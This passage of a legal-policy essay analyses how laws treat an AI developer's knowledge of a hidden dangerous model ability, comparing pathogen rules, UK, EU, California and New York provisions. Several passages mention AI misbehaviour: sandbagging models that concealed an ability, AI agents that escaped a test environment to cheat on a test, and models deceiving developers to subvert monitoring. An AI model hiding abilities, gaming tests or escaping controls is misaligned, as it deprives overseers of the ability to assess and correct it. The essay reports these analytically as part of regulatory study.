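A calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice of rule might matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has the forbidden ability. A $2 million test detects the ability 80 percent of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. Fixing the model would cost $50 million. If the developer doesn't fix it, the ability has a 50 percent chance of coming to light, and the penalty is $500 million. Assume for now that a developer that finds and fixes the ability pays no penalty.

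If a model has a 10 percent chance of having the ability and a test detects it 80 percent of the time, a developer that tests has an 8 percent chance of finding it. Its expected repair cost is therefore 8 percent of $50 million, or $4 million, and the $2 million test brings the total to $6 million. There is still a 2 percent chance that the model has the ability and the test missed it.

Under a knowledge rule, a developer pays $6 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, because without testing it never learns of the ability. It owes no penalty if the test misses the ability, because it still doesn't know about it.

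Under strict liability with no defense for careful testing, the expected penalty for an untested model is 10 percent times 50 percent times $500 million, or $25 million. Testing still costs $6 million, and the developer also pays a penalty if the test misses the ability and it later comes to light. That expected penalty is 2 percent times 50 percent times $500 million, or $5 million, which brings the total to $11 million.

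Under negligence with a duty to test, a developer that skips the test still expects to pay $25 million. A developer that runs the test pays only $6 million, because a court will excuse the developer if the test missed something. The Canadian due-diligence defense would produce about the same figures.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
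| Knowledge | $0 | $6 million | Not testing |
| Strict liability | $25 million | $11 million | Testing |
| Negligence with a duty to test | $25 million | $6 million | Testing |

Negligence gives the developer the strongest reason to run the required test, but no reason to run a better one. Suppose a $3 million test would catch the ability 95 percent of the time. Under strict liability, switching to it would lower the developer's total cost from $11 million to $9 million. Under negligence, the switch would raise the cost from $6 million to $7.75 million, because the developer would pay more for the test and have to fix the ability more often. The developer would choose the better test only if courts came to expect it.

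### The assumptions that matter most

The zero for not testing under a knowledge rule includes only the criminal penalty. A developer whose model breaks into someone's network also loses customers and may face lawsuits. If those losses came to more than $150 million, testing would be cheaper even under a knowledge rule. At $150 million, testing and not testing would each cost $7.5 million.

Knowing what a model can do is also worth money. Toxicity tests rarely help sell a chemical, but customers buy AI models for their abilities, and a model that finds software flaws is valuable to network defenders. If the information is worth more than $6 million to the business, the developer has a financial reason to test regardless of what the law says. This is presumably one reason leading developers already run hacking tests and publish the results. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore probably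 weaker for AI developers than it was for chemical manufacturers.

A developer could still try to learn only what is useful to it. It might measure how well the model finds bugs but never test whether the model can break into a hardened network unaided, which is the fact that matters under the example law. This would work less well as the model improved, because excellent bug-finding results would make it more likely that the model could also break in. Eventually a court might call the missing test willful blindness.

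At a 10 percent chance, willful blindness is not a serious threat because the probability isn't high. If a warning raised the chance to 80 percent and a court treated the developer as knowing because it deliberately avoided the test, not testing would have an expected cost of $200 million. Recklessness could matter even at 10 percent, because an executive who wrote down the calculation above and then declined to spend $2 million would have created good evidence that the company consciously took the risk.

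Penalties also have to be large enough. If the penalty were $10 million, about what DuPont paid, a developer that found the ability would face an expected penalty of $5 million if it did nothing, but would have to pay $50 million to fix the model. It would have no financial reason to fix the model, and so no reason to test, even under strict liability. The chance of being caught matters too. With a $500 million penalty, testing under strict liability is worthwhile only if an unfixed ability has more than a 15 percent chance of being discovered.

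The most important assumption may be that fixing the model ends the developer's liability. Under strict liability, the developer has already committed an offense by possessing the forbidden model before the fix. If it must report what it finds and pay the full $500 million for that earlier period, the 8 percent chance of finding the ability adds $44 million to the expected cost of testing instead of $4 million. Testing then costs $51 million in all, about twice as much as not testing, and strict liability would discourage it more than a knowledge rule does. In this example, testing would remain cheaper only if the law reduced the penalty to less than $175 million for developers that reported their discoveries.

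### Seven days after identification

Some laws deal with this problem by giving people a short time to act after they discover what they have. The *Model Penal Code* says only generally that they must have had enough time to get rid of it, but the rules for dangerous pathogens are much more specific.

The US government keeps a list of "select agents," which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, such as the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola. Anyone who holds one generally has to register. A hospital laboratory cannot know whether a patient's sample contains one before analyzing it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for HHS select agents and toxins* (2013) therefore exempts laboratories from the usual requirements for samples that arrive for diagnosis. Within seven calendar days of identifying the agent, the laboratory must destroy it or transfer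 it under the program's rules. Until then, it must protect the agent from theft, loss or release. It must also report the find, immediately by phone, fax or email for the most dangerous agents, including the smallpox virus.

The laboratory doesn't become an offender by identifying what it has, because the exemption covers the days before identification as well as the week after it. It also has a strong reason to test, since the patient's treatment may depend on the result. An AI developer might not have such a reason. If its seven days began only when it identified an ability, it could prevent them from starting by not testing.

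The same regulations contain a rule that avoids this difficulty. Researchers who study the bacteria behind botulism unavoidably produce some botulinum toxin, one of the listed agents. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the current online text, excludes this by-product if nobody deliberately cultivates or collects it and the laboratory makes the material harmless and disposes of it within 30 days of starting the culture. The 30 days begin whether or not anyone has measured the toxin. An AI law could similarly give developers a fixed period after training ends to test a model and deal with whatever they find. This approach would work better for abilities that existing tests can reveal than for those that need methods nobody has invented.

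The exemption for diagnosis does not help people who find a pathogen in an old freezer. In July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration scientist clearing out a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six vials, apparently from the 1950s, labeled "variola," the smallpox virus. By international agreement, only two laboratories were supposed to hold the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took the vials to Atlanta within a week and later found that two contained live virus.

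Everyone had forgotten those vials, but whoever read the label knew at once what was in them. An AI developer might forget a model it trained years ago and left on a server, and might also never have known that the model had a dangerous ability. A newer testing method could reveal that ability, but only if somebody remembered to try it on the old model.

Forgotten pathogens are not rare. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a September proposal, reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since the regulations took effect in 2003. Some belonged to researchers who had left, and others had obsolete names on their labels. The CDC proposed requiring anyone who holds an unregistered agent without an exemption to report it immediately. But failing to register can lead to civil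 or criminal penalties, so a laboratory that reports a find may also be admitting to a violation. It might be tempted to destroy the vial quietly instead, just as a developer facing the $51 million cost above might prefer not to test.

Laws on images of child sexual abuse solve this by making prompt action a defense. Under US federal law, a person charged with possessing such images can avoid conviction by proving that they had fewer than three and that they promptly and in good faith took reasonable steps to destroy the images or reported them to law enforcement. They must not have let anyone else access the images in the meantime. England's Criminal Justice Act 1988 protects a person who received an image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

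The American limit of two images helps distinguish a collector from someone who came across the material by accident. Counting copies would work poorly for AI, because a developer routinely keeps many copies of one model. A better test might be whether the developer tried to produce the ability and whether it acted quickly once it knew. The choice between destruction and reporting could still be useful, since destroying a model immediately is not always best.

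### What disposing of a model would mean

Deleting a model is harder than sterilizing a laboratory vial because the developer has to find every copy, including backups, versions saved during training, and other models made from it that may have inherited the ability. Deletion also eliminates the model's other abilities. If replacing the model cost $300 million and deletion were the only lawful option, the developer in the calculation above would expect to save money by saying nothing and accepting a 50 percent chance of a $500 million penalty. A law that required deletion in every case would need stronger enforcement than one that allowed a cheaper remedy.

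Restricting access is easier. The developer could stop outsiders from training the model further, limit it to approved customers, and block requests for help with intrusion. This might remove most of the danger, but the developer would still have the weights and therefore possess what the example law forbids. Under the pathogen rules, a laboratory secures the agent while it arranges something more permanent. A developer could likewise restrict access while it applied for a license.

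Retraining the model to remove the ability would preserve most of the model's value, if it worked. But retraining might only hide the ability, as in the sandbagging models where Taylor and colleagues restored it with one training example. A low test score is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

The pathogen rules deal with a similar problem. A laboratory that wants to keep an inactivated virus without following the usual rules generally has to use a method it has validated and then test that no live virus remains. The government can also exempt a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. A regulator could accept a retrained model on similar terms. Testers would try to restore the ability using the best available methods and a reasonable budget, and the model would pass only if they could not do so. In the example case, they should start with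 the training that the outsiders used. Even a model that passed might need another test when a better method appeared.

If the developer has published the weights, none of these measures does much to reduce the danger. The developer can end its own possession by deleting its copies, but anyone who downloaded the file still has the model, and the developer can't retrain those copies or restrict their use. It can warn people, but criminals would learn from a public warning which model to train. Every hobbyist who read the warning would also know about the ability and so have a duty to get rid of the file. A developer would probably do better to warn the government and the people who defend networks first, so that they have time to prepare.

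### The day after the break-in

In the example case, the developer can no longer rely on *Staples* once it learns what the outsiders have done, because it then knows that somebody can make its model break into a hardened network. It may still argue that the outsiders taught the model a new skill, which would make its own copy legal. That argument is also a reason not to delete the model immediately, since the original weights are the best evidence of what the model could do before the outsiders trained it. A developer that quickly destroyed them might also appear to be destroying evidence against itself.

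On the first day, a sensible developer would lock down the weights, end any service that lets outsiders train the model, preserve the test records, and tell the authorities. It could then try to reproduce the break-in on an isolated network. If it succeeded without teaching the model anything substantial, it would have to delete the model, retrain it, or get a license. Seven days might be enough to decide but would rarely be enough to retrain a large model or get a license, so a law with such a short limit should let the developer keep a secured copy while it waits. The duty to report should not depend on finishing the experiment, because a developer that could wait until it was certain would have a reason to investigate slowly.

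When the period for prompt disposal began depends on the version. In versions 1, 2 and 5, it would most naturally begin when a credible report of the break-in reached the company. In version 3, a court that found the executives willfully blind could treat them as having known since they refused to test, in which case the period ran out months ago. Deleting the model now might reduce the sentence but would not undo the offense. The period could also have run out in version 4 if someone on the team had fully understood what the model could do. A legislature that wanted people in that position to come forward could start the period when the report reached a senior manager, but it would then need a separate penalty for companies that kept such reports from reaching senior managers.

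Whatever the deadline, the developer needs to know how the law will treat the six months before the discovery. If prompt reporting protects it from punishment for that period, it has a strong reason to call the authorities that day. Without that protection, its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible while the model is still on its servers and the outsiders still have their copy.

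## What AI laws and bills require a developer to know

The law in the example case is hypothetical, but the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it illegal to possess a tool made for generating child sexual abuse images, which can include an AI model. Elsewhere, the main AI laws require developers to test models, notify regulators and report incidents, but they differ on what a developer must know before a duty begins. Courts have had little time to interpret any of these laws, so the conclusions below about hidden abilities are inferences from their wording.

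### A possession offense that covers a file of weights

Section 72 of the Act adds an offense to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It prohibits making or adapting a thing for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. It also prohibits possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The word "thing" includes programs, services and "information in electronic form," which covers a file of weights. The file itself is the forbidden thing if someone made or adapted it for the forbidden use. A court would therefore not have to decide, as the *Warner* approach might require, whether the ability is a separate object inside the file.

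People charged with possession or supply have a defense if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was an image generator of this kind. The defense is much like section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act, so it raises the same question about the word "prove" as *Lambert*. Because the maximum sentence is five years rather than life, a court might accept placing the heavier burden on the defendant.

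Another defense protects people who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This defense would not help a hobbyist who downloaded an image model for ordinary use and later learned that a previous owner had trained it on abuse images. The hobbyist could plead ignorance for the time before the discovery, but the section sets no period for deleting the file afterward.

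An internet service provider that stores a generator for a user commits no offense if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or disables access once it does know. A hosting company with good reason to be suspicious could therefore avoid liability when a hobbyist with the same suspicions would not.

The defense of not knowing does not extend to making or adapting a generator. Such a defense would rarely help, because someone who makes a thing *for* creating abuse images will almost always know what it is for. The omission suggests that "for use" refers to the maker's purpose, although the section does not say so.

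Section 72 was still not in force in late August 2026. Under the Act, a minister must set the date it takes effect in England and Wales, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set the dates for their equivalent offenses.

### Being able to do something and being made for it

English weapons law has long used the phrase "made or adapted for use", which is part of the definition of an offensive weapon in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953. A flick knife is made for causing injury, and someone who breaks a bottle to use in a fight has adapted it for that purpose. A kitchen knife can injure people just as badly, but it is an offensive weapon under that Act only if the person carrying it intends to use it to injure someone.

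On that reading, a general-purpose image model is like the kitchen knife. It may be able to produce abuse images, but its developer made it to produce pictures of all kinds. Section 111 of the Act, which concerns testing, supports this reading. It distinguishes between investigating whether someone may have made or adapted a technology for creating prohibited material and testing whether people "may" use it to do so. If Parliament had thought that every model capable of producing the images was made for producing them, it would not have needed to include both.

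A government amendment of March 2026 set the wording of the offense. Its explanatory statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), called it a drafting change to clarify how the offense operates. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offense targets models that offenders have "optimised," for example by training them on large amounts of abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, had discovered a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

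The factsheet also says the offense "will not criminalise AI developers," but the Act has no exception for companies that call themselves developers. The factsheet says the offense covers people who adapt, possess or supply a generator. The Act also covers people who make one, so a company that trained a model from scratch for this purpose would be guilty. The factsheet fairly describes how the offense treats an ordinary developer, but it does not bind a court.

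Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, is a useful test of section 72's wording. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, told the House about it in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The BBC reported in 2023 that people were using the model to generate abuse images, and Stanford researchers then found such images in the datasets used to train it. Those images might help explain why the model can generate more, but their presence in a huge dataset does not show that the developers made it for that purpose. Section 72 would probably not cover the original model, but it would cover a copy that an offender had trained further to generate abuse images.

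Suppose Parliament rewrote the example law in the same way, so that it forbade possessing a model "made or adapted for use for" breaking into hardened networks. The developer would probably be innocent in all five versions, because it made a general-purpose model. If the outsiders trained their copy in order to break into networks, they adapted it for that use, but the copy on the developer's server would still be a general-purpose model.

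The developer would also be innocent if it had known about the ability all along. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, a law about what a thing is *for* requires purpose, and this developer would have had only knowledge, like the baker who used peanuts because they were cheap. A law worded like section 72 would therefore not cover a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its general-purpose model and kept the model anyway. That limit is sensible for a crime aimed at people who customize image models to depict abuse, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to control dangerous abilities.

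### When testing is itself a crime

For most dangerous abilities, a developer that tests too little is saving money or avoiding bad news, but the law has obstructed testing for the ability to generate child sexual abuse images. If a test succeeds in producing such an image, the tester has made and possessed illegal material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the responsible Home Office minister wrote that existing law either blocked companies from testing for this ability or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

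Section 72 could make this worse, because a tester who further trained an image model on the task, as Taylor and colleagues did with their sandbagging models, would be adapting it to create abuse images, even if only to see whether it could. The section has a defense for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but few companies would want to rely on it because the tester would have to prove it at trial.

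Section 111 therefore lets ministers make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to a list of offenses, including the one in section 72. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorization, make breaking those conditions an offense punishable by a fine, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw the authorization, and charge fees. The power has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it does not protect anyone until ministers make the regulations and authorize particular testers.

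This arrangement affects what a developer has "cause to suspect." When authorization is not readily available, a developer that never tested has an excellent explanation for its ignorance. Once it is, a prosecutor could ask why a company that had heard rumors about a model it was supplying never applied for authorization. Failing to apply would not by itself make the company guilty, but it would make the defense of not knowing harder to prove.

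A law against possessing models that can break into networks would need a similar provision. Without one, the developer in version 3 could say that testing was the act most likely to prove a suspected offense. The provision would also have to cover models that testers produce, since a model trained to reveal an ability may be more dangerous than the original.

### What a reasonable person would think the tool is for

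Section 99 of the same Act, in force since June 29, 2026, applies a different test to tools for creating fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. It is an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer others a tool "for use as a generator" of such images. Whether a tool is for that use depends on what a reasonable person would think, considering all the circumstances, not on what the accused intended.

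The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create such images without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years. Merely possessing a tool is not an offense under this section.

The government calls these strict liability offenses. In their *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and Ministry of Justice argued that the rule is compatible with the right to a fair trial because the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt what the accused did and what a reasonable person would have thought of it. The accused must prove only the precautions taken, which the accused is best placed to know about. Section 99 is therefore close to strict liability in the Canadian sense, and the reason for putting this burden on the accused is much the same as in *Sault Ste-Marie*.

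How the test applies to a general image model with an unnoticed ability to undress people depends on which circumstances count. If nobody knows about the ability, a reasonable person looking at a design tool would not think that its maker was supplying it for undressing people. If users then discover the ability, newspapers report it, and the company keeps selling the tool unchanged, a reasonable person might say that the company is supplying it for that use, or at least for uses that include it. Under section 99, a tool that was lawful to supply at first could therefore become unlawful to supply later. Later news would not change the answer under section 72, which depends on what someone made or adapted the thing to do.

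The section does not specify whether the reasonable person knows facts that the accused did not. If the developer's own test records showed the ability but no executive had read them, as in version 4, a prosecutor would want the records included among "all the circumstances." The defense would answer that a reasonable person judges a tool by how it looks and how the company sells it. The wording alone favors the prosecutor, since "all" is broad, but records that nobody acted on are weak evidence of a tool's purpose.

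Testing matters more to the defense of reasonable steps, because a developer that never checked whether a misuse was possible can hardly show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike section 72, section 99 therefore gives the developer in version 2 a reason to run better tests. However, the list of offenses for which ministers can authorize testing does not include the section 99 offense. The list does include the separate offense of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, which a test is more likely to involve, and ministers can add other offenses.

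### A duty to find out

Neither offense directly requires anyone to look for an unnoticed ability, but a duty proposed by Baroness Kidron would have. Under the version she moved in November 2025, every provider of an online service, including a generative AI model, would have had to assess how likely people were to use the service to create abuse images. A provider that identified a risk would have had to agree with the communications regulator Ofcom or the National Crime Agency on steps to reduce it. The agency could have imposed penalties of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

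Her explanatory statement said that the duty was meant for services outside the scope of the new offense. But the draft had a weakness that was predictable from the history of chemical testing. It would have fined providers that identified a risk and then failed to agree on or carry out steps to address it. Failing to assess the risk would also have breached the duty, but the draft set no specific penalty for that.

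The House of Lords rejected a later version of the amendment by 145 votes to 121 on March 2, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). During the November debate, Kidron complained that officials always cited legal challenges, operational difficulties and the two agencies' limited capacity as objections to such proposals.

Ministers may still introduce something similar. Section 248 of the Act lets them extend the duties in the Online Safety Act 2023, including those on illegal content, to AI services by regulation. The section defines an AI service as an internet service that is "capable" of generating AI content, so coverage would not depend on what a company's staff knew about any particular danger. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by December 31, 2026, unless it has presented draft regulations before then.

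### Counting computation instead of proving knowledge

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats the developer's knowledge differently. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," which include models with high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since nobody can be sure what a new model will be able to do, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

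A developer always knows roughly how much computation it has used. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion values trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 150 billion values and the same text, it would use about 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The developer can do this calculation before it buys any computing time, and sandbagging by the finished model cannot change the result.

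Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes these capabilities above a computing threshold. According to its preamble, training takes considerable planning, so developers can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. The two weeks can therefore begin before there is a finished model to test. A developer cannot delay the deadline by declining to test the model, as a laboratory can under the seven-day rule for pathogens.

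A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Thorough tests that found nothing would presumably be part of that argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. A model below the threshold might already meet the legal condition because of a high-impact capability that nobody has noticed, but its developer could not discover this just by adding up the computation used.

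Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. If its model were covered, the developer in version 2, which tested it with plain questions and no tools, would very likely breach the duty to evaluate. The breach would consist of the poor testing, whether or not the model had the ability.

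The Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties, but only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently." A developer that tested as well as the science allowed and still missed the ability should therefore escape a fine. But the rule does not require the Commission to prove that the developer knew what its model could do.

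The Act's outright bans treat fault differently. One forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break this ban unintentionally, because the effect is enough. Authorities consider intent and negligence, among other factors, when deciding on a fine, but they can impose one without finding either. The ban would seldom apply to a latent manipulative ability, because an ability that a model has never used has not affected anyone.

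The Act also does not regulate possession itself. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that kept an unreleased research model on a server for six months might therefore have no duty under the Act to evaluate it.

A computing threshold is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. It includes large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous, and better training methods let developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. A law that made it a crime to *possess* a model above the threshold would punish many companies merely because their models are large. The threshold works better for deciding which developers must test their models. Some unnecessary testing is a modest burden for a company that can afford such a training run,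 and the company cannot claim it didn't know the rule applied.

### Foreseeable risk and discovery in California

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, also starts with a computation threshold. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, but a developer counts only if it has itself used that much computation or intends to. The outsiders in the example case, who did only modest further training, would therefore not become frontier developers by working on someone else's large model.

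The law's central term is "catastrophic risk," which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Because the definition includes storage, it comes closer to covering possession than the European rules do.

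A risk can be "foreseeable" even if the developer never thought of it, because the test is whether the developer could have anticipated it. By late 2026, the developer of a very large general-purpose model could hardly call hacking unforeseeable. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess whether their models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to follow its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but SB 53 does not punish a developer for having a dangerous model.

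A developer therefore writes much of the standard it must meet. Running only the cheap tests in version 2 would violate a framework that required realistic break-in tests with tools and further training, but might comply with one that required only cheap tests. The public can read the framework and criticize it, which gives large companies some reason not to promise too little.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the developers in versions 1 and 2 each announced, and believed, that their models could not break into hardened networks. Both acted in good faith, but only the first had tests that made such a confident statement look reasonable. Even the first would have been wiser to say that it had found no such ability.

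SB 53 comes closest to dealing with version 4 in its rules on employees. Large developers must give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting information that they believe in good faith shows a serious danger. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a team used the channel to report signs of the intrusion ability, the executives could no longer say that nobody had told them. The channel would not help if the team failed to recognize what it had seen.

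A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Finding an ability in a test is not by itself an incident. Three of the four situations in the definition require actual harm. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

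This definition is hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Unless the intrusion injured someone or did more than $1 billion in damage, only the category for deception could cover it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which looks like subverting controls, and did so to cheat on a test, which looks like deceiving the company that set it. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a technical barrier is not deception, and that it was running the test to see how well the models could hack. The state could reply that a test of hacking isn't designed to make a model escape. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, which is a poor result for one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

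### When the reporting clock starts in New York

A reporting law has to specify how much a company must know before the deadline starts running. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was more precise, giving a large developer 72 hours to report after learning of a safety incident or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred.

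The second part covers a company that has the evidence but avoids drawing the conclusion. Suppose an engineer reads a log showing that the model has left its test environment, and the company spends three weeks debating how to classify the event. Under the June text, the 72 hours would probably have started when the engineer read the log. But when Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had agreed on changes and signed the bill, her office described a period of 72 hours after "determining" that an incident had occurred. A company might argue that it determines nothing until its investigation ends, which could give it several extra weeks if the investigation is slow.

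Neither wording would have covered facts that appeared only in a log nobody had read. The June text applied only once the developer had learned the facts, whether or not it drew the right conclusion from them.

Under the June text, a developer was also responsible for harm inflicted by a human who intervened, but only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. This test would have been important in the example case because of the outsiders' further training. In version 3, a developer that had received a credible warning would have found it difficult to argue that a later break-in was unforeseeable. In version 1, the dispute would have been about whether the developer could reasonably have prevented a break-in that its own good tests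 gave no sign of.

### Answering for harm under a federal bill

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would leave the question of a developer's knowledge mostly to lawsuits. It would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for defective design, failing to warn, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous product. Like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, it provides for compensation and would not make possessing an AI model a crime.

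Under ordinary American product liability law, a failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the danger was foreseeable. A claim that a product was unreasonably dangerous depends less on what the maker knew. If courts read the bill in the same way, a developer that had not noticed its model's ability might defeat a failure-to-warn claim but still be held liable for an unreasonably dangerous product.

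### The laws and proposals compared

The table gives the EU rules as adopted in 2024, California's as enacted in 2025 and New York's as the legislature passed them in June 2025.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Mental state | Defense or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 72, making or adapting | Making or adapting a thing for creating child sexual abuse images | Probably purpose, from the words "for use" | Preventing or investigating crime; authorized testing, if regulations allow it |
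| UK section 72, possession or supply | Having or supplying a thing that someone made or adapted for that use | The prosecution need not prove knowledge under the express wording | No knowledge and no cause to suspect; for possession, unrequested receipt without unreasonable delay |
| UK section 99 | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | None; a reasonable person's view of what the tool is for | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
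| Kidron's rejected UK amendment | Providing an online service | None for the duty to assess; penalties follow an identified risk | None stated |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Intention or negligence, for a fine | Evidence that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| EU ban on manipulative systems | Objective or effect of distorting behavior, with significant harm caused or likely | None required; fault affects the fine | None for lack of intention |
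| California SB 53, statements | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Good faith and reasonableness | A reasonable statement made in good faith |
| California SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | Discovery starts the 15 days | Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count |
| New York RAISE bill, incidents | A safety incident | Learning of it, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief, starts the 72 hours | None for failing to draw the obvious conclusion |
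| AI LEAD bill | Harm from an AI system | Varies with the type of claim | Depends on the claim; an unforeseeable danger may defeat a claim for failure to warn |
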